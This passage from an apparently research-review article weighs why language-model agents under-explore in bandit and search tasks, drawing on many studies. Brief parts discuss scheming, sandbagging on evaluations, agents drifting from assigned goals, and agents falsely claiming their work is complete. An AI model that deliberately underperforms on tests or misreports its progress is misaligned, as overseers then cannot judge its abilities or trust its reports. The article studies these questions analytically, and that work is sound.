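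The method also assumes that a model tries harder on a small subtask than on a large task. If it makes little effort on both, the researchers will underestimate its ability and its score will be too high. A model might also do better on the larger task, which could be more motivating or give it more chances to notice its mistakes. Everitt and colleagues argue that their results support the assumption, because otherwise the models would have been fully goal-directed or the length of the conversation would have explained the shortfall. But the planning problem shows that these aren't the only alternatives.

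In a commentary titled *GDM paper*, Thomas Kwa objects that scores on the measure are already near the maximum. He notes that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 score over 95% and even GPT-4 scores over 70%, so the measure can't show whether later models are more goal-directed than Claude 3.7.

The ceiling is partly due to how forgiving the tasks are. With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair averages 17 cm. By a rough calculation, a model that reads each block once and stacks the two highest readings will get about 90% of that 2 cm improvement. So a model that could average three readings per block but takes only one would still score above 0.9. A model could therefore score 95% while leaving much of its measuring ability unused. A task in which each extra reading mattered more would be a better test of the weak-pursuit explanation.

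Kwa also points out that the method works only for tasks that split cleanly into subtasks whose results predict the result of the whole task. Most of the work people give to agents isn't like this. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the restriction, but hope that a model's score on tasks that do split up will be informative about those that don't. They say that confirming this would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

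### Whether urging a model to try harder helps

If low effort is the problem, encouragement should help. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" on Information Gathering, its performance improved, and when they told it that its answer didn't matter, it did worse, especially with five blocks. But even with encouragement, the model did much worse than they predicted from its measured ability.

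Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar asymmetry in a much wider range of tasks, including programming, summarization and creative writing. They tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and added a short motivating or demotivating passage before each task. Calling the task meaningless or effort futile consistently shortened the answers and lowered their quality, as rated by another language model. Motivating passages, such as a promise of $1,000 or a threat of punishment, had mixed effects. The models also rated their own motivation from 0 to 100 before each task. These ratings were fairly stable, predicted which of two tasks a model would choose, and correlated modestly with performance (about 0.33).

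So a model's effort does depend on more than its ability, as the weak-pursuit explanation requires. But the demotivating passages are less informative than they seem. One of them included the claim that there was no point in trying hard, and a model that then wrote a short, careless answer may just have been following the prompt. The motivating prompts are a better test, and their mixed results suggest either that the models were already trying about as hard as they could on many of the tasks, or that appealing to motivation is a poor way to make them try harder.

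In some cases, more reasoning effort isn't enough. In the partly hidden mazes that Arghal and colleagues tried first, where the agent had to explore to find the goal, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps, walked into walls, and headed toward dead ends it had already seen. Setting its reasoning effort to high didn't fix this, and neither did giving it access to its earlier reasoning. Its reasoning was almost entirely about its next step and rarely about its past moves. The much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking didn't try to walk through walls, but otherwise made the same mistakes.

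The trials were informal and the researchers abandoned them, so there are no failure rates to compare. They suspect that the models had never trained on similar problems, and that training on mathematics and coding doesn't carry over to mazes. Either way, weak pursuit of the goal doesn't explain very well why a model would reason at length and still head for a known dead end.

### Agents that keep to a goal for a long time

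A general lack of persistence should also make agents drift from their goals. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated investment firm. The agent managed a portfolio with a stated goal, such as minimizing carbon emissions, while news stories and emails from stakeholders pushed it to pursue profits instead. In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profits as a temporary step and then notice for itself when to switch back to its stated goal.

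The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In 240 runs that required a switch, it never put new money into the wrong kind of stock. Its only lapse was a slight tendency, in the hardest runs, to keep stocks it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its goal after only 16 steps.

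Drift depended heavily on how clearly the prompt stated the goal. When the prompt simply said that the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted almost as far as they could, scoring above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. They drifted very little when the prompt added that profit was the only goal and that the agent should ignore emissions completely. A fixed lack of persistence can't explain this difference. The models may have read the first prompt as leaving room for other considerations, as a human fund manager might.

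*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure alone, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with almost no drift. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, many continued in the wrong direction. Some of the others, including the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed to recognize the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently, and GPT-5 mini did so only when the prompt specified that the goal covered the stocks already in the portfolio.

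These results suggest that a persistent agent won't necessarily explore well, and that one habit may affect both persistence and exploration. Arike and colleagues suspect that drift mostly comes from agents copying the pattern of earlier actions in their context. When they replaced an agent's earlier replies with nonsense, more nonsense led to more drift, although most of the correlations they cited as support weren't statistically significant. An agent that copies its own past actions will seem persistent as long as the right action stays the same. In a bandit problem, the same habit would make it stick with the first option that did reasonably well. So exploring too little doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is weakly committed to its goal.

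### Agents that stop early

The results differ when an agent can decide when to stop. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked five models to discover hidden rules by experiment, such as how an invented organism inherits its traits. In one version the agents had to take a fixed number of steps, and in the other they could submit an answer whenever they liked. In a puzzle about sequences of letters, the models averaged between 54 and 99 tool calls with a fixed number of steps, but only 18 to 25 when they were free to stop.

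This may not be strong evidence of weak pursuit, even though none of the models had come close to solving the puzzle, because extra steps often didn't help. When DeepSeek-V3 was free to stop, it cut its tool calls in the genetics task from 71 to 12, and its score went up slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro also made fewer calls in that task and gained about 4 points. But Qwen3-235B lost about 6 points on the letter puzzle when it stopped early. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues varied the number of steps available to the open model GLM-4.5, and it did best on the genetics task with the fewest steps they tried.

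The researchers attribute this to the model accumulating more history than it could handle. When they had it take notes, clear the conversation and start again from the notes, it made better use of a long run. If an agent can't use more information, it loses nothing by stopping early, and doing so may even be sensible.

More recent agents provide better evidence that stopping early can be a real loss. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 665 runs by seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The agents could submit work repeatedly, and only their best submission counted, so they risked nothing by continuing. In 66% of the runs, the agent itself decided to stop, and the median such run had used only 32% of its time.

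Zheng and colleagues estimated how much the agents lost by stopping. They compared each run that stopped with runs by the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that point but continued. The runs that continued gained an average of 4.8 more points out of 100 by the deadline. Runs were not randomly assigned to stop or continue, so the agents that continued may have been the ones that still had ideas. But the gain was about as large or larger when the researchers also matched runs on their recent progress. They also calculated that starting a new run whenever an agent quit, and keeping the better result, would add 4.4 points within the same time limit.

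The agents generally stopped just after submitting something, whether or not it had improved their score. In 87% of the runs that ended this way, the agent claimed in its final message that the work was complete, and it mentioned the time in only 3% of these messages. The agent checked the clock in only 10% of all runs. An agent that cared little about its score might behave like this, but so might one that wanted a high score and wrongly thought it had finished.

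Training may also play a role. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may train models to give short answers and finish tasks promptly, which could conflict directly with measuring blocks as precisely as possible. In the results from Zheng and colleagues, the two models that stopped earliest made the least progress relative to the time they were allowed, but the most per hour worked. That pattern seems more consistent with a learned habit of finishing quickly than with indifference to the task.

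### How much weak pursuit explains

The best evidence for the weak-pursuit explanation comes from settings where getting more information takes extra work. Measuring a block again or running another experiment adds a step, so an agent with other priorities has a reason to stop.

In bandit problems, by contrast, the number of rounds is fixed and pressing an untried button takes no more work than pressing a familiar one, so an agent can reduce its effort only by thinking less. That may matter, since the models in the comparison with humans did much better when they reasoned first. But GPT-4 in 2024 still failed in half of its runs when the only change was a request to reason step by step, so a lack of effort in reasoning explains at most part of its failures. Weak pursuit is therefore a reasonable explanation for why some agents stop before gathering enough information, but a much weaker one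 for why others keep choosing the wrong option.

It also seems unlikely that models explore too little simply because someone else chose the goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose which goals to pursue. People explored gradually and differed from one another, while most models either kept using a single solution they had found or did surprisingly badly. Researchers still set the overall task, so the study isn't a clean test of what a model would do with a goal of its own.

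### What low effort suggests about other goals

Even if a model clearly puts little effort into an assigned goal, we can infer very little about how hard it would work toward a different one. Everitt and colleagues tested only goals given in a prompt, and they state that their scores don't cover goals a model may have picked up in training. Arike and colleagues mention the same limitation.

A commenter had raised this issue earlier in response to *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models* (Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn, 2024), an interim report on related experiments. The commenter pointed out that giving a model a goal in a prompt creates goal-directed behavior artificially. That can be a useful way to study such behavior early, but it doesn't show which goals a model has without the prompt. Similarly, an observer who only sees a person do the minimum at work can't tell whether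 that person is very determined about something else.

This matters most for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims while working toward them. Kwa thinks scheming would require a qualitatively different kind of goal-directedness, more closely related to working out which intermediate steps would help achieve an aim. The block tasks hardly test this, because the prompt supplies the aim and the useful steps are fairly obvious. A model could score 100% on them and still be incapable of scheming, or score 70% because it was trying to do something else.

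A low score could even be a reason for concern. Kwa suggests using the measure to look for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. If a model normally uses its abilities but stops during an evaluation, one possible reason is that it has a goal that doing badly would serve.

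## Sensible choices based on mistaken beliefs about the task

If an agent is wrong about the horizon, the scoring rule or its untried options, exploring very little can be a sensible choice.

### When not exploring is rational

In the earlier example, the agent knows that option A pays off in 60% of rounds. It hasn't tried option B, whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Suppose the agent has N choices left and plans to try B once, then commit to whichever option looks better.

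1. Trying B is worth 1/2 on average, while A would have been worth 3/5. So the trial costs 1/10, or 3/30.
2. Half the time, the trial succeeds. The agent's estimate for B then rises to 2/3, and it chooses B in every later round. The other half of the time, the estimate falls to 1/3, and the agent goes back to A.
3. Before the trial, each later round is therefore worth 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 3/5 = 19/30. Staying with A is worth 18/30, so the agent gains 1/30 in each of the N − 1 later rounds.

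Subtracting the cost from the benefit gives

gain = (N − 1)/30 − 3/30 = (N − 4)/30.

With three choices left, trying B would lower an agent's expected total by 1/30 of a reward. With four it would make no difference, and with 100 it would add 3.2 rewards to the 60 the agent could expect from A. So an agent that has 100 choices left but thinks it has three will correctly reason from that belief that it shouldn't try B, and will miss out on about 3.2 rewards on average.

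This plan slightly undervalues exploration because the agent never reconsiders after committing. An agent that keeps learning can leave B if B starts to fail, so it should be willing to test B with only four choices left, rather than five. On a long task it should also test more than once. With 100 choices, trying B seven times before committing would gain 5.5 rewards. No strategy could gain more than 8 on average, the gain from knowing B's true success rate from the start.

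*Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) proves that in bandit problems, as an agent gives more weight to the future, the average payoff from its best strategy approaches what it would earn if it already knew every option's true value. The payoff lost to early experiments becomes small compared with the later gains.

The agent's beliefs about B can matter as much as the horizon. Suppose it starts out slightly pessimistic, as if it had already seen B fail once. It then estimates B's chance of success at 1/3, and one success would raise this only to 1/2, which is still worse than A. B would have to succeed three times in a row before the agent preferred it, and the agent thinks the chance of that is 10%. If it plans to give up on B at the first failure, its expected gain from trying B is (N − 48)/150, where N is the number of choices. One imagined failure has raised the break-even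 point from 4 choices to 48, although a more flexible agent could break even with fewer. With 100 choices, the expected gain is only about 0.35 rewards.

Whether an agent should repeat a good option also depends on the scoring rule. If every reward counts, it usually should. But if only the single best reward counts, and each option always gives the same reward, repeating an option achieves nothing. An agent that wrongly thought every reward counted would repeat itself far too often.

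### Telling a model the horizon and the scoring rule

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) tested directly in *EconEvals* whether models under-explore because they misunderstand the horizon or the scoring rule. In one task, a model had to buy equipment for as many workers as possible within a budget. It could see what each offer contained and cost, but not how effective each product was. It had 100 attempts, and after each one it learned how many workers its plan would support. Only its best plan counted. The results had no noise, so repeating a plan wasted an attempt.

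Fish and colleagues measured exploration as the share of a model's plans that were distinct. Some models had low rates even though the prompt told them to explore thoroughly and warned that settling on a non-optimal plan would be costly. But the prompt didn't say how many attempts they had or that only the best plan counted. A model could have thought that it had just a few attempts, or that the average quality of its plans mattered.

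To check this, the researchers added the missing information to the prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had explored less than any other non-reasoning model they had tested by March 2025. In one version, they told the model that it had 100 attempts and could use a tool to check how many remained. In another, they also told it that they would judge it on its best plan. Scores are percentages of the best possible result.

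| Prompt | Basic: distinct plans | Basic: score | Medium: distinct plans | Medium: score | Hard: distinct plans | Hard: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27% | 62.3 | 46% | 37.9 | 35% | 35.5 |
| With number of attempts | 23% | 47.3 | 26% | 20.3 | 41% | 18.6 |
| With number of attempts and scoring rule | 28% | 50.3 | 29% | 20.4 | 52% | 11.1 |

Neither message raised exploration consistently. Exploration rose with each piece of information on the hard problems, as the mistaken-belief explanation predicts, but it fell on the medium problems and hardly changed on the basic ones. Scores were lower with both messages at every level, though Fish and colleagues report that the overall decrease wasn't statistically significant. They conclude that not knowing things like the horizon can't be the only reason for the low exploration rates.

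That seems right for this model, but the test had only 12 problems at each level, so some of the changes in exploration may be noise. The newer systems that have superseded Gemini 1.5 Pro may also make better use of the same information.

A model can also be told how many attempts it has without planning around that number. The model started each attempt in a fresh conversation, although it could look up its earlier results and notes. It might have accepted that it had 100 attempts but still treated each conversation as a separate job that called for its best plan. Or it might have understood the situation perfectly but been unable to turn the number into a sensible schedule of tests. The result shows that supplying the number wasn't enough, but it doesn't show which of these explanations, if either, is correct.

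A better test would vary the horizon and see whether exploration changes with it. Psychologists do this with people in the "horizon task". As *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes it, participants make some instructed choices between two options and then get either one free choice or six. Researchers could similarly tell a model that it has 3, 30 or 100 attempts. If it explored equally in all three cases, it would not be using the number, whatever it believed about the task.

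Another task gives a more plausible example of a mistaken belief. Models set prices for 100 periods, and only profits in the last 50 counted. Demand changed over time, either steadily or in cycles, but the prompt didn't mention this. In the basic version, Gemini 3 Pro Preview closely anticipated the changes in 10 of 12 problems, and it often estimated in its notes how fast demand was drifting. GPT-5 adapted much less effectively, and its notes focused more on trying nearby prices.

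If GPT-5 assumed that demand was fixed, it had little reason to keep looking for patterns once it had found a good price. If GPT-5 made this mistake, it wasn't very costly, since GPT-5 still earned 88.6% of the maximum profit, compared with 96.8% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Telling GPT-5 that demand was changing would show whether a false belief was responsible.

### Why more exploration doesn't always bring better results

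The mistaken-belief explanation also requires care about what counts as too little exploration. Fish and colleagues compared exploration rates with scores on a purchasing task and a scheduling task, each at three difficulty levels. In four of the six comparisons, the correlation was modest and not statistically significant.

Newer reasoning models generally tried more distinct purchase plans than older ones. On the hard problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried more plans than o4-mini but scored lower (49.0 versus 60.9). Fish and colleagues interpret the rise in exploration as a change in the models' tendencies, or "character", separate from their ability to do the task.

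The relationship is weak partly because a new plan may provide little information. A model that submits a plan over budget learns only that the plan is too expensive, and a model that changes one item may not learn much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 often made small changes like this. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which scored 99.6 on the hard problems, more often replaced many units of one product with many units of another.

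Whether models use the results of their attempts also matters. In the scheduling task, models assigned workers to tasks without knowing who preferred what. After each attempt, they learned about one or more problems with the assignment, such as a worker and a task that would both have been better off together. On the hard version, the models that rarely repeated a problem they already knew about scored highest. How often a model repeated known problems accounted for 86% of the variation in scores between models. A simple program that picked one reported problem at random and fixed it scored 76.0, higher than every model except GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

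An agent may learn more from a few well-chosen tests than from many poorly chosen ones. A low exploration rate is evidence of a mistake only if the agent could have expected to gain from the tests it skipped.

### What the names of options suggest

A language model often has beliefs about options before it tries them, because its training text contained many uses of the words that describe them. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) tested how these beliefs affect exploration. Their bandit problem had three options with average payoffs of 75, 50 and 25. In the main comparison the payoffs had no noise, so an agent could find the best option by trying each one once.

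The researchers changed only the options' names. Some names were random strings like "f4tjo5". Others were ranks (highest, intermediate and lowest), flattering or unflattering adjectives, or descriptions that could be judged from general knowledge, such as "productive grassland" and "arid desert" for a farmer choosing a field. In the helpful version, the best option had the most promising name. The misleading version swapped the names of the best and worst options.

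The table shows the results when the models recommended clothes to users. A regret of 0 means always choosing the best option, and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB, which ignores names, scored 0.15.

| Model | Random names | Ranks, helpful | Ranks, misleading | General knowledge, helpful | General knowledge, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.86 |
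| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.56 |

With random names, Qwen3 and Gemini did about as well as UCB. When the names were ranks, Qwen3 did almost perfectly if the ranks were correct and almost as badly as possible if they were wrong. Gemini mostly ignored the ranks, but its regret rose to 0.56 when names based on general knowledge misled it.

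This is the best evidence for the mistaken-belief explanation, because it is the only one of the three that predicts such a large effect from names alone. Qwen3 could explore when it had no reason to favor an option, so its failure with misleading names is very weak evidence about how strongly it pursues a goal.

Mistaken beliefs about the task don't explain every failure. OLMo did badly even with random names, and it hardly explored unless the prompt described the task as a bandit problem. The GPT-4 failures from 2024 are also hard to explain this way, because a button's color gives little hint about how often it yields a reward.

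Austin and colleagues also suggest that models judge rewards against a scale they have learned to expect. When the researchers changed the average payoffs to −25, −50 and −75, the models explored significantly more, even though the differences between the options stayed the same. In a separate test, the researchers chose the first option for the model and varied its payoff between −2 and 2. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to try something else when the payoff was below zero. A model that gets 25 from an option may treat that as a good result because it has no evidence that another option pays 75.

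If false beliefs are the problem, correcting them should increase exploration. Austin and colleagues added a warning that the names might be misleading, but this tended to increase exploration only slightly. Exploration rose significantly when they also added "Make sure to explore". The warning's weak effect counts somewhat against the explanation, but a model told only that the names might be misleading could reasonably continue to trust them. The two prompts usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when they were helpful.

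These results come from ten runs per condition, and Austin and colleagues say firm statistical claims would require more runs. The largest effects are too big to be noise, but small differences in the table are weak evidence.

### When prior knowledge is worth trusting

Whether trusting names is a mistake depends on how often they are misleading. Compared with random names, names based on general knowledge lowered Qwen3's regret by 0.12 when they were helpful and raised it by 0.70 when they were misleading. Trusting them would therefore reduce regret on average if they were helpful more than about 85% of the time. The threshold for Gemini is almost the same.

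Names are probably more reliable in most ordinary work than in a benchmark where half of them are misleading. A farmer would be foolish to test arid desert as carefully as productive grassland. Such a benchmark penalizes a model for relying on its priors, which usually helps. So does a benchmark with traps, which are options that look attractive but lead away from the best result. Poor scores on these tests show that a model's priors can be wrong, but not that they make it worse on typical tasks.

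This is still a failure, because an agent can use the names to pick the most promising option first and then check the others if that takes few steps. In a task with three options and no noise, two extra choices would have exposed the misleading names, but the models that did worst didn't check.

Prior knowledge is much more valuable when there are too many options to test. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) asked models to suggest a few promising candidates, then had UCB choose among those for 1,000 rounds. In one task, the options were 1,682 movies, and the rewards depended on how much a particular user liked them. They repeated this for 943 users.

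With ten candidates, movies suggested by Mistral 7B earned an average total reward of 735 and those suggested by Qwen 2.5 earned 672, compared with 570 for a random selection. With 19 candidates, both models' suggestions earned about 675 to 680, compared with 617 for one random movie from each genre. Both models were fairly weak. Telling them to ignore the movies' popularity made no significant difference.

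Harris and Slivkins also gave GPT-4o the abstracts of research papers and asked it to suggest titles. The reward was the similarity between a suggestion and the real title, where 1 is a perfect match. In the six physics fields for which they give detailed results, five suggestions led to average rewards of 0.68 to 0.83, while a comparison method that searched other papers for suitable titles led to 0.39 to 0.52. The papers were newer than GPT-4o's training data, so the model couldn't have memorized the titles.

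The comparison is a little unfair, since the model can write a new title while the other method has to reuse an old one. But the basic point is convincing. When there are thousands of options, much of exploration is thinking of good things to try, and language models can be useful for this even if they are bad at dividing their choices between five buttons. Harris and Slivkins found the models less impressive at working out the best choice from past results. GPT-5 mini was perfect on simple bandit problems, but every model did worse than a basic linear regression on larger tasks where the best option depended on the circumstances.

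Scientific experiments are a more demanding test of prior knowledge, because a plausible idea may be wrong even if nobody is trying to mislead the model. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose batches of experiments from seven existing datasets. The datasets covered problems such as improving a protein or finding the best conditions for a chemical reaction. One version of the prompt gave the real names of the chemicals, while another disguised the task completely by replacing the chemical choices with everyday categories such as cars and trees.

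Knowing the real task helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments on average, with a wide uncertainty range (−0.2 to 2.6 batches). Sometimes the knowledge was harmful. In one dataset, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the chemical component that gave the best results. When GPT-5.4 saw the name of a particular protein, it chose too many amino acids of a certain type, although that type gave worse results on average. No one designed either case as a trap. A model's priors are likely to be least reliable on new research problems, where exploration also matters most.

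### Whether the mistaken-belief explanation can be refuted

Explaining behavior by mistaken beliefs is risky because almost any choice looks rational given some belief. Even an agent that tries B once, succeeds, and then abandons it could be acting rationally if it thinks B can succeed only once. Armstrong and Mindermann described a version of this problem with invented goals instead of invented beliefs.

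One safeguard is to require that the beliefs respond to evidence. An agent might reasonably expect a task to end within three rounds, but if it still expects this after thirty rounds, it has been wrong many times, and a sensible agent would have noticed. The belief could excuse not exploring at the start, but still holding it at round 30 would mostly be a different failure, an inability to learn how long the task lasts.

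Another safeguard is to measure beliefs separately from choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease, and in separate conversations asked what they would do. The researchers assumed very little about what the models wanted, but ruled out preferences that depended directly on the case description. Without this restriction, they point out, any pattern of actions would count as rational.

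Their method can show that a stated belief isn't the one behind a model's actions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, but recommends treatment more often for those who turn out to have it. Its actions must depend on information that its stated probabilities leave out. If the stated probabilities do guide its actions, those actions should also change systematically as the probability rises. All the models' stated beliefs were imperfect, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

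*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) similarly finds that when models decided whether to accept contracts they might fail to complete, their decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of success. This standard of rationality is fairly lenient because it assumes only that a model prefers more profit to less, which allows for almost any attitude to risk.

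The same approach would work for exploration. Researchers could ask a model how many choices it expects to have and how good it thinks B is, then calculate whether those beliefs justify staying with A. If the model answers that it has 100 choices left and that B could have any success rate, but it never tries B, mistaken beliefs don't explain its behavior.

Researchers can also give a model the right beliefs and see whether its behavior improves, as *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) does. In the paper's simplest task, one of several boxes contains a prize. The agent can guess which one or check a box first, but each check reduces the prize's value, say by 20%. Suppose there are two boxes, with a 60% and a 40% chance of holding the prize. Guessing then earns 60% of the prize's original value on average, while checking one box reveals where the prize is and earns 80%. If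 the chances are 90% and 10%, guessing is better because it earns 90% on average. When the prompt included the probabilities, even the small model Qwen3-8B could follow the best strategy.

In more realistic tasks, models have to estimate the probabilities themselves. Ding and colleagues asked a model about obscure facts, and it had to decide whether to answer from memory or look up more information. The better choice depended on how likely it was to know the answer. Its stated confidence was off by an average of 62 percentage points, presumably because it was much too confident. A model that wrongly thinks it knows the answer has no reason to search. Correcting these estimates with past results reduced the average error to about 3 points, and models given the corrected estimates made better decisions about when to explore.

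This supports the idea that false beliefs cause some under-exploration, but it also makes that explanation less distinct from the ability-limit one, because the model's false belief came from being bad at judging its own knowledge. Someone else can correct such a belief only if they have the relevant data. That is feasible for trivia questions but much harder for a new research problem, where nobody knows how promising the untried options are. So a sentence in the prompt may not fix under-exploration even when a false belief is the direct cause.

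Akke and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that mistaken beliefs don't fully explain the models' failures to explore. They had another language model estimate each model's beliefs about the options from its reasoning, then checked how those beliefs changed with new results. All five models overreacted to new data, with or without the real names of the chemicals, whereas models clinging to their priors would have changed their beliefs too little. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results with misleading names, because in that experiment the models often received no data about the options they had dismissed.

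The models also seemed to know that they should explore, since they mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces. But their stated intention to explore had almost no relation to how new or informative their choices were. They kept choosing experiments similar to those already in the prompt, and an explicit instruction to explore made no difference. When the researchers removed the past results from the prompt and let the models use them only through a statistical tool, the models favored uncertain options about as much as Thompson sampling does.

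A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it makes decisions, so the 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. But the effect of removing the past results doesn't depend on that reasoning, and a false belief about the horizon, the scoring rule or the chemicals can't easily explain it, because all three stayed the same.

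## Losing track of evidence and failing to act on it

The ability-limit explanation is that a model has the right goal and understands the task but gets one of the steps wrong. A bandit problem has four steps. The agent has to record each option's rewards, estimate each option's average reward and how uncertain that estimate is, work out how much it would gain by learning more, and choose an action accordingly. An agent that fails at just one of these steps can end up repeating the same option.

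### Working out one choice and making another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) looked for the step that fails in Gemma 2, an older family of small open models from Google with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models chose among ten colored buttons for 50 rounds in each of 64 bandit problems. The prompt stated the number of rounds and the goal of maximizing total reward.

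When the models reasoned step by step, the smallest tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. They did nearly all their exploring in the first ten rounds, and giving the smallest and largest models 100 rounds didn't lead them to try more buttons. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models behaved similarly.

With 20 buttons, the largest Gemma models tried only 45% of them. That is less clearly a mistake, because 50 rounds are too few to test 20 buttons properly, and the two larger models had lower regret than UCB over those rounds.

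The small and large models got stuck for different reasons. Schmied and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row, then checked which button each model would press next. The smallest model pressed the most frequent button 96% of the time, even though another button in the history had given higher rewards. The largest did so 14% of the time and usually pressed the button that had given the highest rewards. So the smallest model was mostly copying, while the largest used the rewards in its history but rarely tried buttons that weren't in it.

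The researchers then tested the largest model for a knowing-doing gap, in which a model states the right action, or the facts that imply it, but does something else. They asked the model to write out the UCB strategy, calculate each button's score and act on the scores. They counted its reasoning as correct if it calculated the highest score for the right button. The table shows each outcome as a share of all decisions.

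| Reasoning | Followed UCB | Chose the best button already tried | Chose something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% |
| Incorrect | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

The top row adds up to about 90%, although the paper's text gives the share of correct reasoning as 87%. When the model reasoned correctly, it made the greedy choice 64% of the time and followed its own calculation only 24% of the time.

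Avoiding these errors didn't require difficult arithmetic. UCB gives an untried button an infinite score, so a choice counts as greedy here only if at least one button is still untried. The model only had to notice that an untried button comes first.

In one response, after 11 rounds, the model correctly counted four presses of the blue button and seven of the green one, but it put green's average at 0.92 instead of 0.79. It gave the untried buttons infinite scores and wrote that they were "highly prioritized for exploration". Yet it also wrote that green had the highest score, and it pressed green because that score was "high enough to warrant another try".

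The model had every fact it needed here but compared them incorrectly, so the claim that it knew the right action is slightly overstated. If this response is typical, the failure occurs at the last step, between scoring the options and choosing one.

Schmied and colleagues also forcefully told the model to prefer untried buttons and hinted that an infinite score always beats a finite one. The results stayed about the same. This counts against both rival explanations, since the model had no reason to think exploring was unwanted, and urging it to explore didn't help.

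Weaker models can fail earlier, when working out which option is best. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three options and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's main problem was this calculation, and it identified the best option in only 13.7% of steps. It then chose that option 41.6% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. A model of the same size trained to read scientific papers efficiently did slightly better, at 16.5% and 50.3%.

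### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues next trained the two smaller Gemma models with reinforcement learning. Each model wrote out its reasoning and pressed a button, and the training made reasoning that led to higher rewards more likely. The researchers then tested the models on new bandit problems.

After training, the share of buttons the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points, and its regret fell. It also copied less. When the history contained ten or fewer repetitions, it chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, although the rate stayed high after many repetitions. The benefit to the 9-billion-parameter model is less clear. The main text reports lower regret, but the appendix describes a case in which the untrained version did better, perhaps because 50 rounds were too few for the trained version to benefit from its extra exploration.

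So even after training on the reward itself, the smallest model still left about half of the buttons untried. Other changes did more:

- A bonus of 1 during training for each new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. This pays the model to explore, so it doesn't show that the model learned when exploring is worthwhile.
- Training on examples of UCB's choices brought regret down to about UCB's level, whether or not the examples included reasoning.
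- Forcing the model to try every button once at the start gave large improvements at every size. In an earlier version of the paper, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) reported that this almost closed the gap between the largest model and UCB.

The last result suggests that the largest model could use evidence fairly well once it had some from every button, even though it didn't reliably collect that evidence on its own. This isn't a very demanding test, though, since always choosing the button with the best results so far probably works quite well here after one try of each.

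The amount of reasoning also affected performance. Doubling the reasoning limit during training from 256 to 512 tokens raised the smallest model to the level of the trained 9-billion-parameter model. Without written reasoning, the trained model barely matched the untrained model with reasoning.

The researchers also trained the smallest model to play tic-tac-toe, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Its average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. It reached only 0.45 when the prompt didn't list the legal moves, so the model still had trouble keeping track of the free squares, even on a nine-square board.

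### Three searches with traps

Bandit problems are small enough that a table of averages can hold all the evidence. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on three larger search tasks. The prompt stated how many queries the model had and told it to maximize its reward, which was the best result it found. The answers to its queries had no noise. Each task contained a trap, an inferior solution that was easy to find early.

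In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve by asking for its height at positions it chooses. The curve has seven low hills and one narrow peak at least four times as high. A run that finds only the low hills scores about 0.25 out of 1.

In TreeSearch, the model explores a branching network of 772 points with hidden rewards, and it can only query points next to those it has already visited. Some branches start with high rewards but barely improve, while others start low and climb steadily to the best rewards.

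In MaxSatSearch, the model guesses the values of 15 true-or-false variables and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions its guess satisfies. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition that requires four particular variables to be right at the same time. A guess that fails this condition can't score above one third. Getting only three of the four variables right earns nothing toward it, so small improvements to a guess don't lead toward the solution.

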